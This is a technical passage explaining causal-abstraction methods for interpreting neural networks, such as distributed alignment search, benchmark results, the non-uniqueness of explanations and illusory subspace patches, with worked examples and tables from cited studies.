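Using rotations assumes that a variable occupies fixed directions in activation space, so that a weighted sum of activations can recover its value. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and the idea goes back to Paul Smolensky's 1986 work on neural networks. It is plausible because later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use information in this form.

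A rotation cannot isolate every variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. If the same symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie along one line, so no rotation can separate them. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

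### Distributed alignment search

An experimenter rarely knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network and the number k of coordinates that will hold the variable.
2. Fix the network's weights and start with a random rotation R.
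3. Draw a base b and a source s, and compute M(b, s), the algorithm's answer on b with the variable set to its value on s.
4. Run the network on b, with the first k rotated coordinates taken from s.
5. Adjust R to make M(b, s) a more probable output, and repeat from step 3 with new pairs.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

Step 5 lowers the loss

L(R) = −Σ log p_R(M(b, s)),

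where the sum runs over the training pairs and p_R is the probability that the patched network gives to the algorithm's answer. IIA itself would not work as a training objective because it changes in jumps, whereas this loss responds to every small change in R. Interchange intervention training uses the same comparison to change the network. DAS changes only the description of the network's activations. To align several variables at once, the experimenter gives each its own set of coordinates and may take their values from different sources.

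Searching through groups of neurons by trial and error is much slower than DAS, which took just over eight minutes. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and testing them all at the speed Geiger and colleagues measured would take about 19 years.

### The equality task

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, to test whether networks compared the objects within each pair before comparing the results. They represented each object by four random numbers and trained small ReLU networks with three hidden layers. The trained networks got every test example right, even with objects that had not appeared in training.

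They tested this algorithm alongside two others that also solve the task. One has a single intermediate variable for whether the first two objects are equal. The other stores only the identity of the first object and makes every comparison in the last step. The table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer. Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The brute-force search tried groups of adjacent neurons. The last column comes from replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons.

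| Intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Nearest whole neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| First equality only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| Identity of first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The 99 per cent for the first equality is consistent with the main hypothesis, since a network that computes both equalities also computes the first. The competing algorithm, which stores an object's identity, did no better than chance. IIA for both equalities was at most 67 per cent in the second layer and at most 53 per cent in the third, as expected if the network had already begun to combine them. The DAS figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the pairs used to train the rotation.

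Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates for the first equality merely stored the objects' identities. They trained another rotation within those coordinates to find the first object's identity, but it reached an IIA of only 51 per cent.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but adding "not" to both reverses the direction of the inference. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100 per cent. However, a second rotation could separate the coordinates for the relation into the identities of the two words, with an IIA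 of up to 98 per cent. The network had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. Copying both words from the source also copies their relation, so the original test could not distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words.

A learned map can also fit an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it could not raise IIA if the hidden layer was small, but it could if the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. The wider layer gave the search many more random connections to exploit.

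### Price comparisons in Alpaca

Later in 2023, Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale*. They asked it to say yes only if a given price fell between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. The amounts ran from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars, and the researchers kept the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made more mistakes outside that range. Within it, 85 per cent of the answers were right.

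Ordinary DAS needs a separate search for each value of k, which is expensive when an activation has 4,096 coordinates. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns k together with the rotation. It gives rotated coordinate i a weight

mᵢ = σ((i − l)/β) × σ((u − i)/β),

where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and l and u are learned boundaries. The patch moves the coordinate a fraction mᵢ of the way from its base value to its source value. As training proceeds, β shrinks, so the weights approach 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them. Successful alignments needed only 5 to 10 per cent of the coordinates for each variable.

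The table compares four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. Each IIA is the highest over the layers and token positions tested.

| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | 60% |
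| The two bounds, stored together | 72% | 60% |

The random rotations give a baseline for the score possible without finding any variable. The two algorithms with boundary checks score 36 to 40 points above this baseline, and the other two score 10 to 12 points above it. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a patch sometimes turns a wrong answer into the one that the algorithm predicts. The boundary checks appeared most clearly around the tenth of Alpaca's 32 layers, just after the price, and then at the final token before the answer.

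A rotation with 16.8 million parameters might have overfitted its training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested their alignments on new ones. A rotation trained with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 94 per cent with those bounds and 95 per cent with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. For the algorithm with two boundary checks, IIA was 83 per cent when the prompts had irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

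They also trained Boundless DAS on a network of the same design with random weights. The best IIA was 69 per cent, little better than the 66 per cent from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero on the new prompts. These transfer tests are stronger evidence for the boundary checks than the original scores, but they do not rule out other algorithms. Wu and colleagues note that a failed search would not have shown that a variable was absent, since the network might represent it non-linearly.

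### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Early studies used different tasks and scores, which made their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed tasks, models and pairs of inputs. One part tests methods for finding circuits. The other tests methods for finding variables, and each of these methods must supply an alignment map and a choice of coordinates.

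For multiple-choice questions, the proposed algorithm finds the right answer's position and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base labels its options A to D, and the source labels its options P to S and has the right answer in second place. Patching the position from the source into the base should make the model answer B, the base's second label, while patching the letter should make it answer Q. The different labels distinguish the two variables, because with the same labels both patches should produce the same answer.

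On grade-school science questions in Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 88 per cent IIA across layers for the letter and 76 per cent for the position. A method that learned which unrotated coordinates to patch averaged 82 and 63 per cent. In the best layer for each variable, however, the unrotated coordinates did better than DAS for the letter (99 per cent against 94) and worse for the position (80 against 88). The advantage of rotation therefore depends on the variable. Scores were much lower for the carried digit in two-digit addition.

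DAS did best overall among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without a specified target variable, did no better than unrotated coordinates. The benchmark left out questions that the model answered wrongly, so these scores don't show how it makes mistakes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among methods later submitted to the benchmark, those using non-linear functions brought substantial improvements. This could mean that some variables do not lie along fixed directions. However, a more flexible map can also raise IIA simply because it can fit more, and an unrestricted map can fit almost anything.

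*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, May 2026) proposed a faster way to decide where in the network to look for each variable. The method records how intervening on each variable in the algorithm changes the output over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each candidate location. It then matches variables to locations with similar effects using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. The experimenter can patch the matched locations directly or run DAS only there.

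The table gives results for multiple-choice questions about colours in Gemma-2 2B. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

| Method | IIA for position | IIA for letter | Average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS in every layer | 92.2% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 510 |
| DAS where PLOT points | 88.1% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 25 |
| PLOT with principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
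| Selected autoencoder features | 71.3% | 79.9% | 75.6% | 15 |
| Selected unrotated coordinates | 78.8% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 14 |

PLOT also revisited the equality task, using networks of the same design. Patching individual neurons gave an IIA of 99.3 per cent, almost the same as the 99.7 per cent for DAS. In one network, six neurons were enough for the first equality and five for the second. The 2023 search had tried only adjacent neurons, so its 60 per cent understated how well patching could work without rotation. Rotation made more difference in a recurrent network that added four-bit numbers. There, PLOT's best result with groups of neurons was 79.2 per cent, compared with 93.6 per cent for principal components and 99.1 per cent for DAS.

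Chang and colleagues warn that a high IIA supports a match between variable and location on the pairs tested, but does not by itself establish an exact transformation or a constructive abstraction. Both relations require a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and a successful patch specifies only how to change the network.

Pairs whose base and source share the variable's value can also inflate the score, because even an irrelevant component usually passes them. Chang and colleagues therefore report separate scores for pairs that change the variable and pairs that do not. On the equality task, both scores were about 99 per cent for each variable.

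### A circuit with an unused variable

Even perfect agreement under every intervention can leave doubt about whether a network uses a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard show this with a circuit they call M*, which gives the same answers as the original equality circuit, M. Let eq(x, y) be 1 if x and y are equal and 0 otherwise. The rules of M* are

D1 = eq(A1, A2),
D2 = eq(eq(A1, A2), eq(A3, A4)),
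C = D2.

D2 works out the whole answer from the four inputs, and C copies it. Nothing reads D1.

Now let B1 = D1 and B2 = eq(D1, D2). This map is one-to-one, since each pair of values for D1 and D2 gives a different pair for B1 and B2:

| D1, D2 | B1, B2 |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

For binary values, eq(x, eq(x, y)) is always y. Applying this to the definition of B2 gives B2 = eq(A3, A4), and applying it to D2 gives D2 = eq(B1, B2). The re-described circuit therefore has the rules B1 = eq(A1, A2), B2 = eq(A3, A4) and C = eq(B1, B2), which are the rules of M.

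An intervention on B1 has to replace B1's rule while leaving the rule for B2 alone. To find out what this means in M*, we can convert back using D1 = B1 and D2 = eq(B1, B2). If B1 is 1, then D1 must be 1 and D2 must be eq(1, eq(A3, A4)), which is just eq(A3, A4). The other cases work in the same way:

| Intervention in M | New rule for D1 | New rule for D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | eq(A3, A4) |
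| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | 1 − eq(A3, A4) |
| Set B2 to 1 | unchanged | eq(A1, A2) |
| Set B2 to 0 | unchanged | 1 − eq(A1, A2) |

Setting B1 thus means changing two rules in M*, including the one that produces the answer. Changing D1 alone does not affect the output. For example, on the input 1111, D1 and D2 are both 1. Setting D1 to 0 leaves D2 at 1, so C is still 1. In M, setting B1 to 0 would make C 0. The output stays the same in the new coordinates because changing D1 flips both B1 and B2, and the two changes cancel.

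Interchange interventions through the map give the result M predicts for all 256 pairs, an IIA of 100 per cent. For example, the base 1111 has B1 = 1 and B2 = 1, and the source 1011 has B1 = 0. Swapping in the source's B1 gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 1, which convert back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 0, so C is 0, as M predicts. Patching D1 directly gives an IIA of only 50 per cent. The scores differ because the map itself compares B1 with B2 during the conversion back and writes the result into D2.

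No linear map of D1 and D2 could do this. Two interventions on B1 show why. The first has base 1111 and source 1010, and the second has base 1110 and source 1011. In each intervention, D1 is 1 on the base and 0 on the source, while D2 has the same value on both. A linear map would therefore add the same amount to D2 each time. But under M, the output should fall from 1 to 0 in the first case and rise from 0 to 1 in the second, and adding the same amount to D2 cannot produce both changes.

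Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. If the class includes every one-to-one map, M* implements M, even though D1 has no effect on the output. If the class includes only linear maps of D1 and D2, M* no longer implements M.

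## Why one network can match many algorithms

M* matches M only under a map that does part of the computation. But a network can match several rival algorithms even when the experimenter patches whole units without a learned map.

Suppose a network for the binary equality task has a layer of four units that copy A1 to A4, and later layers that output 1 if the sum of the copies is even. Suppose we align the copies of A1 and A2 with "A1 equals A2". If the base is 1111 and the source is 1011, patching these two units changes the layer to 1011. The sum is then odd and the output is 0, as the original algorithm predicts. We can also align the copies of A1 and A3 with "A1 equals A3", or the copies of A1 and A4 with "A1 equals A4". All three pairings have an IIA of 100 per cent on all 256 pairs of inputs, even though the layer computes none of these equalities.

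The scores are perfect because the output depends on any two digits only through whether they are equal. This holds for every pair of digits at once, so the three results are consistent. They would mislead only a researcher who took one of them to show that the network had already made a particular comparison. By contrast, the first layer of the hand-built equality network can't hold "A1 equals A3", because its units H1 to H4 are all 0 on both 0000 and 1100, and A1 equals A3 only in 0000.

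An explanation of a network usually identifies an algorithm, where the network holds each variable, and which components matter (the circuit). The usual tests can accept several algorithms for one network, several locations for one algorithm, and several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map is not unique even for a fixed network and a fixed algorithm.

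### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that pass these tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two binary inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit.

They did this in two ways, following the two main strategies in the field. In the circuit-first search, they ran each part of the network on its own and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read every neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with their readings of the neurons feeding into it. In the algorithm-first search, they took two algorithms for XOR, tried to align each algorithm's variables with every group of neurons, and kept the alignments with an IIA of 100 per cent.

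| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| Consistent readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Circuits with a reading, in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect minimal alignments of the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect alignments, and in more than one place.

One circuit can have many readings because a neuron can take many values, while a logic gate takes only two. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible binary inputs. A cut-off between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut-off between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The rest of the circuit may rule out one of these readings, but often both remain possible.

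Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one minimal alignment, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. The true circuit counts may be higher, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept nearly all of the network.

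These numbers partly reflect how simple the task is. XOR has only four distinct inputs, which form 16 pairs of base and source, so an alignment has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that perfectly performed those layers' part of the task. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209, since each of these can complete it. This count covers only circuits, so it does not show that the larger network matches several algorithms.

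### Harmless differences and real conflicts

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour by the same standards but with different algorithms, or with the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition is strict, and some of the differences it counts are harmless.

One algorithm may be a coarser version of another. For example, the equality algorithm with a variable for only the first equality is a coarser version of the one with variables for both. Any network that implements the finer version also implements the coarser one, because composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation.

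Two researchers can also find the same variable in different places without contradicting each other. If a transformer's residual stream carries the variable unchanged from one layer to the next, a patch at either layer will work. The researchers disagree only if one of them claims that the variable exists nowhere else.

A third harmless difference is a change of coordinates within the group of units that holds a variable. In the hand-built equality network, H1 and H2 together hold B1. Describing them by their sum and difference instead changes nothing, provided that the experimenter always patches both. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) divide a model's variables into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They prove that a one-to-one re-description preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only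 if it rearranges values within each block and then, optionally, moves the coordinates to new positions.

They show what goes wrong with two binary variables, X₁ and X₂, each in its own block. Let the new coordinates be

Y₁ = X₁ XOR X₂ and Y₂ = X₂.

Setting X₁ to 0 now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, which doesn't set Y₁ to a fixed value. Recovering X₁ also takes both new coordinates, so the two variables no longer have separate locations. The equation for an exact transformation still holds, but the parts no longer match. The map that turned M* into M mixes its variables in the same way, since B2 compares D1 with D2.

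A re-description that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction, because the theorem concerns only what is guaranteed. Suppose the blocks are {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, and the algorithm uses only X₁ XOR X₂ and X₃ XOR X₄. Replacing X₁ with X₁ XOR X₃ and X₂ with X₂ XOR X₃ mixes the blocks, but X₃ cancels when the two new values are XORed, so the algorithm's variables keep the same values.

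Accounts conflict when they predict different results for some experiment on the network. The three pairings conflict at the first layer of the hand-built network, where patches rule out two of them. In other cases, a new input is enough to rule out an account. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a tiny model with two inputs that are always equal. Its output depends only on the first, but an abstraction that attributes the output to the second still meets the formal definition. Interventions that always give both inputs the same value can't show which one matters, but running the model on (0, 1) does.

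One reader of the post commented that this can happen to any abstraction. If an account of a model is valid on n inputs, someone can build a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on one more. The account is valid for both models on the original inputs but fails for the second when the new input is included. Another reader suggested adding the condition "x₁ = x₂" to the post's account. The post's author agreed that this would make the account's predictions correct, but did not agree that it would then describe the mechanism, which uses the first input even when the two are equal.

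The author is right that the condition does not repair the explanation. But the puzzle depends on ruling out the experiments that would settle it, and experimenters can run those experiments on a neural network. They can try unusual inputs, or overwrite one value while leaving the other unchanged.

Experiments may never settle some disagreements between explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare these to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a network can accept several explanations. Researchers who want a single explanation cannot simply choose the smallest circuit, because using one more neuron does not by itself make an explanation wrong.

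### Matching any algorithm for a task

So far the competing algorithms have had something to do with the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the alignment map they need have nothing to do with it except the right answers. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that satisfies five assumptions:

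1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for texts and for digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation from which the later layers produce it, without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
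5. The network solves the task.

The abstraction allows a different one-to-one map at each layer. It covers interchange interventions, including those that take their values from runs with earlier interventions, but not interventions that set activations to arbitrary values.

The proof constructs the maps layer by layer. An example with one layer, an algorithm with one intermediate variable, and numbered inputs shows how this works. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can give the activation for input 5 the new coordinates (5, 5) and the activation for input 9 the new coordinates (9, 9). The first coordinate represents the variable. Patching it from source 9 into base 5 gives (9, 5), which no input produces. The map has to turn (9, 5) back into some activation, and so far nothing determines which.

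The proof therefore uses an activation that no input produces and that the later layers turn into the algorithm's answer for base 5 and source 9. Such an activation always exists. By the third assumption, at least one activation leads to that answer, and because the network is continuous, so do all the activations very close to it. There are uncountably many of these, while the inputs and their combinations account for only countably many. Doing the same for every pair of inputs makes IIA 100 per cent.

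The map built this way is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of base and source inputs. Each entry is an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer for that pair. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues themselves call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The copying layer satisfies it, but the first layer of the hand-built equality network does not, because it gives 0000 and 1100 the same activations. Real networks seem to lose less information. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The fifth assumption matters only for runs without an intervention, because the map and its inverse then cancel, leaving the network's own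 answer.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the DAS experiments with non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. They measured IIA on pairs they had not used in training.

The networks trained on the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 units. With rotations, the two equalities were easy to find in the first layer and hard to find in the third, as is usual. This pattern had seemed to show where the network held its variables, but it disappeared with non-linear maps, which gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to 100 per cent in every layer. Even in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50.

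One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50 per cent in the trained networks with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues checked whether the networks had lost the information. No two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations, and ten repetitions gave the same result. But the activations had bunched together. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed in at least one equality. To recover the first object, a map would have to magnify very small differences.

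The map reached an IIA of over 99 per cent on its training data when trained on only 1,000 interventions, but no higher than 55 per cent when trained on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit such a complicated function.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on the indirect object task. Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name, Juana. Patching in the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to Kristi.

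Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm could be aligned even with the two smallest models, with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Their scores were lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of such small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

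The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA from the first step to the last, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance.

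When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five differently seeded versions of the largest model, however, they found no good alignment for one version that had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough. Even so, a flexible map can reach perfect IIA on a network that has learned nothing.

### Rocks, walls and separate parts

The theorem revives an old problem in the philosophy of mind. If a computation is just a sequence of states, almost anything can count as performing it. For example, a machine might go through the states P, Q, P. A rock warming in the sun also goes through three physical states, and if we label the first and third P and the second Q, the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. Hilary Putnam gave an argument of this kind in 1988, and in 1992 John Searle argued that a wall could run a word processor if its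 molecules contained a pattern with the right structure.

Both arguments treat the state of a computation as a single unit. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that most interesting computations have states with several parts, such as the cells of a memory. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate component for each part of the state, and these components must affect one another as the computation's rules require. The labels on the rock don't meet this condition, since they apply to the whole rock at once. They also don't specify what would have happened if the machine had started in a different state.

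Causal abstraction imposes both of Chalmers's requirements, since it matches variables to separate coordinates and compares the effects of interventions. Yet Geiger and colleagues, who draw this connection in their paper on computational explanation, regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. The maps in the proof give every variable its own coordinate and reproduce the effects of every permitted intervention. But each coordinate may depend on all the activations in its layer, which is not what someone asking for separate parts has in mind. Chalmers's reply therefore works if we have to specify the parts before looking for a match, but not if any one-to-one re-description can supply them.

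The theorem is also narrower than the argument about the rock in that it applies only to systems that already give the right answers on a task, and only to algorithms for that task. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the result could even be useful, because the proof provides a method for controlling a network in terms of any algorithm that describes its task, and for changing one variable without disturbing the others. But the method's practical value is doubtful if the map has to contain the answer for every pair of inputs, because anyone who could write down such a map would already know what it was supposed to reveal.

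### Restricting the maps

Most researchers respond by restricting the maps. The usual proposals are to allow only linear maps, penalise complex ones, compare the score with one from a control task or an untrained network, and test the map on new inputs. Three cases from this section and the last help show what each restriction achieves: the untrained Pythia models, the circuit M* with its unused variable, and the layer that copies its inputs.

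**Linear maps.** Allowing only rotations or other linear maps resolves two of the cases. It excludes the map that turns M* into M, and rotations did not align well with the untrained Pythia models. Linear maps can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answer. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to detect whether the second of three pairs matched and at least one of the other two did as well. One algorithm for this task checks "first and second" and "second and third" separately. Another checks the second pair once and then "first or third". In the later layers, linear maps aligned better with the algorithm that checks the second pair once, while IIA for the other approached 50 per cent.

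It is still only a hypothesis that networks store information linearly, and a linear search will miss a variable stored in some other way. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results for Pythia because those results track the model's performance, but they say they cannot make this argument formal. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later showed that linear maps can also produce spurious matches, as can rotations under stricter conditions.

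Linearity doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Patching whole units is more restrictive than any rotation, yet all three pairings still scored perfectly at the copying layer. Méloux and colleagues' 159 alignments also used groups of whole neurons.

A researcher could penalize non-linear maps for their complexity instead of banning them. The Pythia results suggest that this would be informative, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. Researchers have applied the same idea to probes. Some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe and the labels together.

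It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for its complexity. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't specify how many points of IIA an extra layer should be worth, and Sutter and colleagues point out that the debate over probes never settled the matter either. A small penalty lets the lookup table back in, while a large one excludes variables that the network really does store in a complicated way. A spurious map can also be simple. The map from M* to M consists of one comparison between two binary values, so almost any penalty would let it through.

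A control task trains the same kind of map on an arbitrary variable to show how much the map can fit through flexibility alone. For instance, the variable could record whether a sentence has an odd number of letters. A made-up algorithm gives the right answer when this variable has its true value and the wrong answer otherwise. The variable always has its true value on ordinary runs, so the algorithm is always right on them and the theorem applies. A sufficiently flexible map will therefore align the algorithm with a network that never counts letters. If the arbitrary variable scores as well as the real one, the real one's score is weak evidence that the network computes it. Arora and colleagues applied similar controls to causal methods in 2024.

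The result depends on which control the researcher picks. In the equality experiments, the algorithm that stored the first object could have been the control. It stayed near 50 per cent, so the non-linear map would have looked selective, even though the same kind of map exceeded 80 per cent on networks with random weights. Controls also don't help researchers choose between two sensible algorithms that both score higher than the controls, such as the pairings at the copying layer.

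A more direct check is to repeat the whole search on a network with random weights. This exposes the problem with the non-linear maps for Pythia, which already scored 100 per cent on the untrained network, so training could not improve their score. But for Boundless DAS on Alpaca, the untrained network did little better than always giving the most common answer, so the high scores for the boundary checks must depend on something that Alpaca learned.

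If the baseline is high, this kind of map would have succeeded whether or not the trained network contained the variable, so the network may still contain it. A low baseline shows that training made a difference, but not which algorithm it produced. For example, a network that learned to copy its inputs and then add them up would beat an untrained one on all three pairings.

**New inputs.** The main Pythia experiment used new test sentences that reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues reran it on the largest model with entirely different names in training and testing. The untrained model failed even with a complex map, while the trained model still had a perfect IIA with non-linear maps and a fairly high one with rotations. The earlier success on random weights had therefore depended on seeing the same names in training. Of the study's checks that allowed non-linear maps, this one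 separated the trained model from the untrained one most clearly.

It matters how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The equality task uses fresh random numbers for every object, so its test inputs were also new, but they came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and the untrained networks still exceeded 80 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether an account must hold for new inputs before its variables count as real.

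M* and the copying layer pass on all 256 possible pairs of binary inputs, so there are no more binary inputs to try. Only a third input value, besides 0 and 1, could separate the three pairings by behaviour.

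## Interventions that create the effect they seem to find

Probes can find information that a network never uses, and so can patching along a learned direction, even if the alignment map is only a rotation. The direction may combine a part of the activations that carries the information but never affects the output with an unrelated part that affects the output but normally carries no information. The patch joins them, so the output changes as if the network normally used the information.

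### Joining two directions

Suppose a layer has two units, and its activation is (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input. Later layers use only the second unit, which is 0 on every input. Patching either unit, or both, therefore leaves the output unchanged.

With DAS, an experimenter can also patch along a diagonal such as v = (1, 1)/√2. The source lies at 1/√2 along this direction and the base at −1/√2, so the patch moves the base by √2 along v:

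(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second unit is now 1, which never happens on an ordinary run, and the later layers respond to it. Patching the other way, from (−1, 0) into (1, 0), gives (0, −1). The sign of the second unit therefore depends on the source, although this unit carried no information about either input before the patch.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built the same effect into a small network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Without patching, the second unit is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third. The table shows the result of patching from the source input 1 into the base input −1.

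| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| First unit | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Second unit | −1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| First and second units | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | 0, 1, −1 | 1 |
| Third unit | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The diagonal patch produces the source's output for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100 per cent, the same as the third unit's.

Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected, because no value along it would change the output. They call the second unit's direction dormant, because swapping in values from other real inputs has little or no effect, but other values would change the output. If the patched direction makes an angle θ with the disconnected one, the patch changes the dormant coordinate by

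cos θ sin θ × (difference in the disconnected coordinate).

The effect is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference. A search for large effects should therefore mix the two directions about equally.

### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect object circuit. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the repeated name's position, and the name movers, which use that signal. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. Its hidden layer has 3,072 units and its output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations do not affect the output.

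They used DAS to find one direction for name position in these hidden activations and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They then patched between sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and versions with the first two names swapped. A successful patch should make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". The table shows the share of the normal logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

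| Patch | Logit difference removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP, patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but most of this effect depended on a component that the output weights map to zero. Patching the whole hidden layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. The direction's zeroed component had a length of about 0.65 and the remaining component about 0.75, close to the equal lengths that the formula predicts. In the residual stream, neither control made much difference.

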